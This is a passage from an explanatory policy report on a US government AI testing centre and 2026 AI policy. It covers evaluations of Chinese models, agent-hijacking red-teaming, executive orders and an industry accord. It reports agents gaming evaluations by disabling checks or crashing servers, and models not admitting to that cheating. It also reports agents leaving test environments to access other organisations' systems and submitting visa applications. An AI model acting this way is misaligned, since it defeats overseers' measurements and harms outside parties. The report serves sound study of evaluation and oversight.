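Politicians used the findings at once. Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, hoped they would win votes for a bill to keep DeepSeek off government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). Lutnick said the results showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, a post on Hartford's personal blog, called the evaluation a political hit piece and objected that there was no evidence of backdoors, spyware or stolen data. NIST's key findings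 include none of these, although looking for backdoors in adversaries' systems is one of CAISI's duties. But a model can be unsafe to build on even if nobody planted anything in it, and an agent that gives login codes to a stranger has a real flaw. Hartford's complaint is stronger against Lutnick's wording than against the hijacking tests.

### Later assessments of Chinese models

CAISI never repeated the whole set of tests in its later reports on single models.

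| Models | Published | Capability | Cost | Hijacking | Harmful requests | Political narratives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

In CAISI's test, answers from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, matched about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions by then, so these figures aren't comparable with DeepSeek's from September. Neither 2026 report includes a political test, although the Action Plan had called for one.

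NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* concentrates on how far China is behind. To turn nine benchmarks into one number, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its capability. CAISI finds the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the results, then puts the capabilities on a scale where every 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800, compared with 749 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, 999 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With its 460-point lead, GPT-5.5 should solve more than nine in ten of the tasks at which V4 Pro has an even chance.

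On this scale V4 Pro was about level with GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own figures had shown it level with models only two months old. CAISI's estimate is more trustworthy, because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and two of them were not public, so DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model on those two. However, outsiders can't check the private benchmarks.

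The estimate that China is "eight months behind" is also an average across abilities that differ widely, and a different choice of benchmarks would give a different number of months. V4 Pro was almost as good as GPT-5.5 at competition mathematics, scoring 96 or 97% on all three benchmarks, but it solved only 32% of a set of hard hacking puzzles, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. CAISI estimated the 32% from a sample of the puzzles.

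The 2025 result on cost had reversed. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model left after CAISI removed those that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. That filter may be a little unfair to the American models, since a model with a higher price per token can still be cheaper if it uses fewer tokens. CAISI published the result anyway, which is some evidence that its duty to promote American AI did not determine what it reported.

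### GLM-5.2

The most thorough of the 2026 reports is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai, another Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI judged it probably the most capable model that anyone could download then. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The table gives CAISI's scores, in per cent, for GLM-5.2 and three American models.

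| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench (building attacks on browser flaws) | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
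| FrontierScience (olympiad science problems) | 74.5 | 83.0 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 98.6 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 100.0 |

The hijacking tests took place in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI combined four things an attacker might want with three places to hide malicious instructions, and for each combination used the best of 31 publicly known attacks. None of them worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software that keeps inventing new attacks. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other downloadable models but not as long as the closed American ones. This second test covered only one goal and one hiding place, so CAISI was right to say only that GLM-5.2 is "probably more robust" than other downloadable models. The result also makes it hard to treat DeepSeek's weakness in 2025 as typical of Chinese AI.

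GLM-5.2's refusals depended on how CAISI put the request. It refused most of the 30 cyber requests that had an openly malicious purpose, even when CAISI used a jailbreak. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building attacks on browser flaws, over as many as 300 messages each. Defenders build such attacks too, so refusing isn't always right, but a criminal could evidently get help by leaving out the criminal purpose. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models.

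In these refusal tests, CAISI ran the American models with all the safeguards their companies add for the public, such as separate programs that screen questions on dangerous subjects. It ran the Chinese models without such safeguards, because a person who downloads a model gets none. The comparison is realistic, but it compares finished products with bare models. CAISI also warned that anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can alter it to stop refusing, so its refusal scores are a best case.

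### What these reports reveal about American models

CAISI measured the capabilities of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 using versions with their extra safeguards switched off. Otherwise it would have measured how often the models refused the tasks. A safety tester needs to know what a model can do if its safeguards fail, and CAISI had enough access to find out.

ExploitBench is the closest thing in the report to a published test of a dangerous capability. CAISI gave each model a flawed version of the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, along with the patch that repairs the flaw, and told it to build the most powerful attack it could. The test covered 41 flaws. A model's score is the share of milestones it reached, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes. Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached 57.2% of the milestones, more than two and a half times GLM-5.2's share.

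For somebody worried about cyberattacks, that gap means that the most dangerous model in the table is American, but CAISI presents it mainly as an American lead over China. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test of a later Moonshot model, does the same. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gave the model's overall score as 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for unnamed leading American models.

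The GLM-5.2 report covers weapons in much less depth. Its biology test records whether a model answers and how much detail it gives, but not whether the answer is correct. A model could do badly on it by giving long, useless replies, so the test can't show whether GLM-5.2 would help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The report has no test for chemical weapons.

### Attacks on agents

CAISI built on the AI Safety Institute's first experiments on agent hijacking, published in January 2025. According to NIST's slides of March 2026, security benchmarks often overestimate how well a model would resist an attacker who adapts, because they reuse the same attacks. CAISI's software invents attacks by trying many, keeping the ones that work best and varying them, and CAISI measures how much effort it takes to break each model.

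NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan, whose data CAISI analysed with the UK institute and several AI companies. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models, and every model was hijacked at least once. Some models were hijacked far more often than others, and more capable models were not reliably harder to hijack. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the less resistant ones, but not the other way round. A company that tests its agent only with attacks designed for less resistant models will therefore overestimate how safe it is.

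All of this assumes an attacker. Nobody hijacks the hypothetical agent that finds a password while fixing a bug, but some of the same defences would stop it. Limiting an agent's access works whether an attacker is directing the agent or the agent has made a bad decision itself. When CAISI sought public advice on agent security, it asked, among other questions, how to "constrain and monitor" what an agent can reach once it is in use, and it received about 400 replies.

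In February 2026 CAISI put much of this work under a new programme, described in NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. The programme has three parts: helping industry write standards for agents and lead in international standards bodies, supporting open-source protocols that let agents work with other systems, and researching agents' security and identity. Another part of NIST was asking for comments on how to identify agents and decide what they are authorised to do, which the agent with the found password got wrong.

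NIST's reasons for the programme were commercial. It warned that without confidence in agents the country might face "stunted adoption", and it spoke of "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". From April, CAISI was to hold listening sessions on what was keeping particular industries from using AI. A standard written to reassure customers can still make agents safer, but the two aims diverge when a danger doesn't put customers off or when the safest advice would be to wait before adopting them.

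### Models that cheat in tests

In December 2025 CAISI published a study of how AI agents cheat on its tests. It defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how evaluators built it, in a way that makes the measurement invalid. The definition covers two types of cheating. A model may find the answer somewhere it shouldn't have been able to look, or it may satisfy the automatic grader without doing the task.

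CAISI had too many records of old tests for people to read, so it used AI models to review them. NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains the procedure. Three models each received the record of a test, a list of known ways to cheat on it with examples, and the intended solution. Each returned a verdict on whether cheating had occurred and a confidence score from 1 to 10. CAISI counted cases where the average score was 5 or more, and people then checked every case in which cheating had succeeded.

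| Benchmark | What models did | Runs solved by cheating (at least) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer code in which somebody had already fixed the bug | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code that suited only the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's own version) | Knocked a server offline instead of exploiting the intended flaw | 4.8% |

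NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations* describes a task in which GPT-4o was supposed to write a request that would trap a server in an endless loop. It sent endless random data instead, until the server stopped responding, and the grader counted that as a success. In another task, OpenAI's o4-mini had to repair a program in which a built-in check was failing, but it switched off the check instead.

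The percentages are low partly because they average over models. On SWE-bench Verified, five models each attempted 498 bugs. Only o4-mini succeeded by disabling checks or writing code specific to the tests, which it did five times, or in 1% of its attempts. The figures are also minimums, since the reviewers may have missed some cases, and they come from tests that CAISI had run for other purposes, so they are unsuitable for ranking models. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. On Cybench, where the goal is to find a secret string of text, all 14 models sometimes tried to guess the string, and some did so in most of their attempts, but none guessed correctly.

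Some of this hardly counts as cheating. CAISI admitted that it had never told the models not to look up Cybench answers online, and that its CVE-Bench instructions didn't tell them to use the intended flaw. A person given the same instructions might well have done the same. According to NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI has since rewritten the rules, moved its coding tests offline and limited the hacking tests to approved websites.

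Alignment researchers have worried for years about this behaviour, which they call reward hacking. Developers train many models by rewarding them for success on tasks, and a model may learn to collect the reward without doing what its developers wanted. For example, a coding model rewarded whenever the tests pass may learn to tamper with the tests. NIST's *Background* to the study makes this connection and cites experiments in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic gave models tasks that were impossible to do honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

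CAISI nevertheless treated cheating as a measurement problem. It did not ask whether a model understood, or should have understood, that a solution was unwelcome, and it called models' willingness to go against the spirit of their instructions a "separate and important issue". This was sensible for its purpose, because a wrong score is wrong whatever the model understood. But what the model understood, or should have understood, is the question that matters for the agent that finds a password. CAISI's own tests included a close parallel, in which agents found the answer to a Cybench puzzle in a configuration file where CAISI had left it by mistake.

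The UK institute later came closer to addressing that question. According to CyberScoop, it reported in July 2026 that all the models it had tested for cheating, which came from OpenAI and Anthropic, had tried to cheat and "did not reliably report this behavior when asked". Dishonesty about breaking a rule is harder to attribute to unclear instructions than breaking the rule itself.

Cheating also threatens the rest of CAISI's work. If a model can score well on a hacking test by looking up the answers, the government will misjudge how dangerous it is, and models that follow the rules will look weaker than they are.

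### Methods of measurement, and the five priorities

Much of CAISI's remaining output is advice to other testers. By March 2026 it had produced a draft guide to running automated benchmarks, a paper on the statistics of test results and another on monitoring AI systems after release. The latest is NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft released on November 24 under the centre's newest name. "SI" is what the administration now calls AI, and uplift means how much better people do at a task with its help than without. Researchers use such comparisons to find out whether a chatbot would help someone build a bomb, and whether it makes office workers more productive.

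These methods are useful for safety whatever the motive for developing them. They fit less easily with the five priorities in the March slides. The Chinese assessments clearly serve the aim of tracking competition with China, and the hijacking work serves the two aims about securing and protecting American AI. None of the five involves testing whether a model does what its developers intend. CAISI still studied cheating, because it needs scores it can trust to track competition with China.

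### The record of 2024

According to NIST's list of publications for the two bodies, the AI Safety Institute drafted guidance in 2024 to help developers evaluate and reduce the risks of their models, and published two accounts of tests it had carried out with the UK institute before a model's release. The entries from the renaming to May 2026 include several evaluations of Chinese models that were already public, but no account of a test on an American model before its release.

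The contrast is real but rests on small numbers, since the old institute published only two such accounts in its short existence. The change is in whose models the public learns about and when. In some ways CAISI has published more than the old institute did. Its reports on Chinese models include long tables of scores and detailed descriptions of methods, and in the cheating study it is unusually frank about the faults in its own tests.

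CAISI's private work may be quite different from what it publishes. Under the agreements it had with three frontier companies in March 2026, it shared test results with them in confidence. Those tests could include deception or loss of control, or only hacking and weapons. In November, the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. At that point, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page still featured the July assessment of GLM-5.2 as news, along with the cheating study from the year before.

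Jake Taylor, who helped to set up the centre and now runs an AI company, thinks this kind of secrecy is a mistake. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026), written after models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each broken into other organisations' systems during tests, he argued that the government should check powerful systems against safety benchmarks that are public and that people can interpret. But models can look up the answers to public benchmarks, as CAISI's own study shows. CAISI could keep the questions private and still publish the scores, as it already does for Chinese models.

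## Why did testing before release return in 2026, and in whose words?

The White House took a new interest in pre-release testing in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic built a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In June, Trump signed an order that treats the most capable models as a cybersecurity problem and doesn't contain the word "safety". Over the summer, AI agents that companies were testing broke into outside systems. Some broader safety concerns reappeared in an accord that Trump and six companies signed in September, but it leaves the checking to the companies.

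The government had never entirely stopped testing. CAISI still had the voluntary agreements that the AI Safety Institute had made with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. In 2026 more companies joined, the security agencies got a leading role, and the president, who had spent a year removing constraints on AI developers, signed the policy.

### Mythos and the May agreements

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because of safety concerns. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) places it in a new class of models that can find cybersecurity flaws with extraordinary speed and precision. Axios reported that the Trump White House was preparing to become a "gatekeeper" for such models, fifteen months after Trump set out to free AI from government constraints.

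Cyber risk was well suited to persuading officials who distrusted talk of speculative harm. If a model writes a working attack on a web browser, a tester can run the attack and watch the browser fail, without having to accept a forecast about superintelligence. The government is also at risk, because it uses much of the same software as everyone else.

In early May, a day after reports that the administration was considering pre-clearance of new models, the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that CAISI could evaluate the companies' models before and after release and do related research with them. The department had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Action Plan and Lutnick's instructions to CAISI. The 2024 versions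 had covered safety risks in general, while Lutnick's instructions focused on national security, but it is unclear how far the change narrowed the joint research under these agreements.

Officials described this in terms of security, while the press described it as a turn toward safety. NIST had announced the first two deals in 2024 as agreements on "AI safety research". In 2026 the Commerce Department wrote that CAISI would "advance the state of AI security", and Chris Fall, the centre's director at the time, spoke of understanding frontier AI "and its national security implications". Fall also said that the agreements helped the centre work "in the public interest", which is about as close as the announcement came to the older language.

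### Order 14409, step by step

Trump hesitated to go further. In May he postponed a White House ceremony over concerns about a similar policy, then signed Executive Order 14409 less than two weeks later, on June 2, according to *Trump killed his own AI order* (O'Brien, 2026). He signed it without a public ceremony or a livestream. The day before, the European Commission had confirmed its own agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (PPC Land, 2026).

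Trump opened the order by praising his own deregulation. The United States leads in AI, he wrote, partly because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The testing procedure comes in section 3 of the text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), and works as follows:

1. Federal agencies develop classified benchmarks that measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and use them to set a threshold.
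2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building crosses that threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and other officials. A model that crosses it is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government has to protect the company's secrets.
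4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Every step that involves a company is voluntary. Trump also specified that the section does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Even if the NSA finds that a model is extremely dangerous, this procedure does not allow the government to stop its release.

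The procedure makes most sense as a way to give defenders a head start. Suppose a model can find hundreds of unknown flaws in the software that hospitals use. If everyone gets the model on the same day, criminals can start looking for flaws when the hospitals' engineers do, and the engineers also need time to write and install patches. With early access, the engineers can fix many of the flaws first. Trump ordered a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate this work by checking reported flaws, deciding which are most urgent and distributing the patches.

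A head start is much less useful against other dangers. Thirty days is too short to develop a vaccine if a model can help somebody design a virus, and patching hospital software doesn't stop an agent from ignoring the limits of its task. The order would not cover a model that is very good at biology unless it is also good at hacking, whereas Biden's 2023 order covered both abilities.

In other ways the new threshold is an improvement, because it measures what a model can do. Biden's provisional rule counted the operations used in training, which is a poor guide to ability, since a small model can be dangerous and a huge one harmless. But a company could work out for itself whether it had passed 10^26 operations. To check a model against the new threshold, it has to ask the government, because the benchmark is secret.

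The order's 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, which may be much earlier than its public release, although press accounts often describe them as a period before the public release. If a company planned to give a model to banks and power companies on September 1 and to the public on November 1, the government could have it from August 2, 91 days before the public did. The 30 days are a maximum, so a company could offer two days and still follow the order.

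The AI Safety Institute's 2024 agreements, which gave the government voluntary access to models, are a closer precedent for the arrangement than the Biden requirement that Trump revoked. PPC Land wrote that the arrangement "closely mirrors" that requirement, but Biden's order required reports, not access to the models.

The order gives no named role to CAISI, the institute's successor. Trump put the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of designing the procedure, and told them to consult NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Biden's 2024 memorandum had also assigned classified cyber tests to the NSA, while a civilian institute tested for a wider set of risks. In June 2026 the only tests that determined a model's status were about hacking, and the NSA, a military intelligence agency, made the final decision.

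### The words in place of "safety"

The table compares Trump's wording with Biden's on the same subjects.

| Subject | Biden, October 2023 | Trump, June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Title | "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use" | "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" |
| Aim | AI that is "safe and secure" | "AI innovation and security" |
| What could go wrong | "substantial risks" | "new national security considerations" |
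| Models of concern | "dual-use foundation models" | "covered frontier model" |
| Abilities of concern | Helping to make weapons, automating cyberattacks, evading human control | "advanced cyber capabilities" |
| Tests | Red-team tests | "classified benchmarking process" |

Trump wrote "security" where Biden had paired it with "safe", and he wrote mostly about protection from enemies. In the policy section, he promises to harden computer systems against "external threats" and to protect American ideas from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". He doesn't mention alignment, loss of control, biological or chemical weapons, or discrimination. The word "risk" appears once, in "insider-risk", which concerns disloyal or careless staff. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House fact sheet for the public, likewise lists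 the aims as stronger cybersecurity, protected infrastructure and continued American leadership.

AI agents do appear, but as tools of criminals. Trump told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including those "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data". That describes a thief who sends an agent to steal medical records, but not the agent that finds a password while fixing a bug, because nobody employed that agent to break the law.

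The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for members of Congress in July, concluded that the order continued "an apparent shift in focus" from safety to security. Its example of safety was encoding alignment with human values, and its example of security was protecting AI from cyberattacks. The service also said the voluntary system could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short.

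Some of the missing vocabulary appeared three days later, on June 5, when Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on the government's own use of AI for national security. The Congressional Research Service quotes his requirement that such systems be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Officials evidently understood that a system might fail to do what its users want, and they cared about this when the users were soldiers and intelligence analysts. But the requirement covers only systems that the government adopts, so it does not protect the public from other models.

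The administration was also willing to compel companies when it was worried enough. By early July it had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. This was apparently the same episode as June's temporary restriction on foreign users. The administration acted outside the voluntary procedure, so companies could reasonably doubt how voluntary their cooperation would be in an emergency.

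Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, called the June order "an important step in the right direction". He told CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, that voluntary frameworks were not enough and that the government needed the power to block systems posing "an unacceptable national security risk". Aguirre used Trump's vocabulary to ask for a much stronger policy than Trump's.

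### The August framework

The agencies had until August 1 to work out the details. On August 3 and 4, the White House went over a finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) says that Nvidia and other leading companies attended the August 4 meeting, and that its purpose was to end confusion about how the government would regulate frontier models.

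Goryachev says the framework offers government tests up to 30 days before public release and early access for trusted partners, and sets a classified threshold. If that is accurate, the testing window was closer to public release than the June order required. Outsiders couldn't check this because the government did not publish the framework.

Nolan reported that smaller AI companies complained about the secrecy. A large company whose executives had met officials at the White House knew what to prepare, while a start-up with a capable model might not know whom to call. Vance had warned in Paris that safety rules tend to favour a "massive incumbent". Unpublished rules that the incumbents have seen also favour them, even when the rules are voluntary.

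In September, advocates sent a letter asking for the framework to be published. There are good reasons to keep parts of it secret. Developers could train their models to do well, or deliberately badly, on a published benchmark, and publishing a test built around unpatched flaws could help attackers. But the June order describes only the benchmarking process as classified. It doesn't require secrecy for the rest of the framework, such as who may apply, how long a review takes and what the government may do with a model while it has one. The administration could publish those rules without revealing the tests.

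### The summer's agents

Companies were losing control of models during testing while officials were still designing a procedure for models about to be released. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents. In early August, Nolan reported that OpenAI had explained how autonomous agents coordinated in an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

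These incidents exposed two gaps in Order 14409. First, the government's 30 days begin when a developer is nearly ready to share a model with outsiders, but these models did their damage earlier, during the developers' own tests. Even a perfect review in the final month would have come too late. Second, the policy was built around adversaries, but no foreign spy or criminal had directed the agents, so it offered little to the organisations whose systems they entered.

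The incidents still looked like hacking, which made them easy for the administration to recognise. A model that quietly gave dishonest answers would have been just as much a failure of alignment, but harder to fit into a cybersecurity policy.

### The White House Accord

On September 29 Trump met technology executives at the White House and signed a two-page document with six of them. One page contains the text and the other contains the signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but the document's own title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super Intelligence" is his new official name for AI, which he had ordered federal agencies to adopt the same day.

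Each company promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment.
2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the work, receives reports from the other three layers and sees that the company fixes what they find.

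The language of safety returns in this document. According to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the signatories wrote that every company is responsible for developing its technology "safely". They promised to monitor "the capabilities and alignment of their models" in areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and to make sure models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". They also agreed to meet regularly on standards for AI safety.

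The promise about unintended access covers the case of the agent that found a password almost exactly. It applies when a system does something its developers didn't intend, even if there is no attacker or criminal purpose. It also applies during training, when the June order would usually not yet apply.

"Alignment" is more ambiguous. In the Action Plan, officials had used it to mean a Chinese model's agreement with Communist Party talking points. Here it appears beside "capabilities" and most naturally has its technical meaning. But the signatories tied it to areas "like" cybersecurity and chemical threats. A company could read the promise narrowly, as a duty to make sure its model refuses to help with nerve gas, but not to check whether the model deceives its developers about ordinary work. Since "like" introduces examples, the promise could also be read to cover such deception.

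The accord doesn't name loss of control. The phrase "risk losing control" appears in the news agency report that webindia123 carried as *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), but there it describes the executives' earlier suggestion that they slow down frontier development. The four layers leave out that suggestion too. The accord also doesn't mention discrimination, so it offers nothing to an applicant whom a bank's lending model treats unfairly.

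### What an auditor would check

The auditor checks whether the controls "are operating as intended", which is a narrower question than whether they are good enough. Suppose a company's control is a weekly review of every system its agents have entered. If an agent breaks into a hospital's network on Monday and the reviewers find out on Friday, the control has operated as intended, even though the agent was in the network for four days. A company can therefore pass this kind of audit with weak controls, although the auditor could still point out that weekly reviews are too slow.

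The results go to the company's own board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino notes, and the four layers include no report to the government, no duty to publish and no penalty. Trump called the commitment "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

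Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, saw the accord as making self-regulation Washington's official answer to the summer's failures. According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), Vance said at the meeting that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. His view of regulation had barely changed since Paris, but his administration now asked the companies for safety work in return.

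The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Amodei, the industry's best-known advocate of slowing down, told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump's leadership, and seemed to consider the matter settled. Huang said "Safety is how trust is earned", which is close to Gina Raimondo's 2024 argument for Biden's AI Safety Institute.

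Self-regulation has some merit because company engineers see a model long before any official does and can change a test environment the same afternoon. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) considered the accord a positive step in many ways, but one that left questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in the Center for AI Safety newsletter issue *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, described the promises as commitments to "AI safety practices". The same issue introduced a campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down, which would go far beyond what the six companies had accepted.

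According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, OpenAI already had people doing something like the second layer's work, and their warnings didn't change what the executives did. The fourth layer is meant to deal with this by letting a committee of independent directors overrule a chief executive. How well it works will depend on whether warnings reach the committee and whether its members are willing to delay a profitable product.

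### The task force and the December deadlines

The accord had no dates. In early October, Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

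The force's first action came after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). On his first day in office, Trump had revoked Biden's requirement that companies report their test results, including reassuring ones. His officials were now asking for reports again, but of incidents instead of test results.

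On December 3 the force met the six companies, and the White House published the dates they had agreed on. Musk's company now appeared as SpaceX instead of xAI. The table is based on Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | Commitment |
| --- | --- |
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
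| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

In June, Trump signed an order on the same models without using the word "safety." Six months later, his White House was asking companies to form teams for "model safety."

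The commitments are easy to meet. As Stan points out, there is no date by which the auditors must finish, so a company can hire one on December 31 and give it nothing to do for months. The deadline for hiring an auditor is also a month before the deadline for having minimum standards to audit. Under the last item, a company only has to aim for a meeting. Still, a deadline makes it possible to catch a company that has done nothing, which was impossible under the September text.

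### Safety under another name, or cyber defence?

The government's policy in 2026 can be read as a return to safety policy without the word "safety", or as a narrower policy of cyber defence that left the remaining risks to the companies. The main documents differ in ways that are relevant to both readings.

| | Order 14110, 2023 | Order 14409, June 2026 | Accord, September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
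| Dangers it names | Weapons, cyberattacks, evading human control, and social harms such as discrimination | Cyberattacks, theft of American technology | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; misalignment; unintended access |
| Who examines the model | The company | Federal agencies | The company; its auditor checks the controls |
| Who learns the results | The government | The government, and developers "as appropriate" | The company's board |
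| Is it compulsory? | Yes, the reporting | No | No |
| Can the government block a release under it? | No | No | No |

The cyber-defence reading clearly fits the June order better. The benchmarks measure hacking, the NSA decides which models count, and early access is meant for repairing software. If officials had wanted a general safety review under another name, they could have included biological weapons in the threshold without using any word Trump disliked, because Lutnick had already put biosecurity on CAISI's list of demonstrable risks.

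CAISI's agreements complicate this reading a little, because the government was testing for more than hacking. The centre has tested models for dangerous chemical and biological abilities as well as cyber ones, and in May it gained access to more companies' models. But this broader work depended on a small centre with unstable leadership, while the president's order gave the cyber tests to much more powerful agencies.

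The accord fits the first reading better, at least in its subject matter. Alignment and unintended behaviour were absent from the June order but returned within four months. The timing suggests that the incidents brought them back, though the executives' call to slow down came in the same weeks and may have mattered as much. The visa applications are the best single piece of evidence, because a government concerned only with cyber-defence would have had no reason to respond to them. The State Department's account describes a model doing something it shouldn't have done, with real consequences. It doesn't describe a theft or an attack, and no enemy was involved.

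Yet the government gave itself the smallest role in alignment, where the list of dangers was longest. It proposed to examine models itself for hacking ability, but for alignment it asked companies to examine their own models, hire somebody to check the controls and tell their boards. Biden's order had also relied on companies' tests, but the results went to the government. Under the accord, a company that discovered its newest model deceives its developers could report this promptly to a board committee, satisfy its auditor and release the model without telling the government.

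## What did the order to say Super Intelligence change?

On September 29, 2026, the day six AI companies signed the White House accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. Agencies now have to use the new term for all AI, including a bank's lending model, while researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses people in nearly every field. The order did not change any law or any duty of the government's AI testing centre.

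### From a complaint to an order

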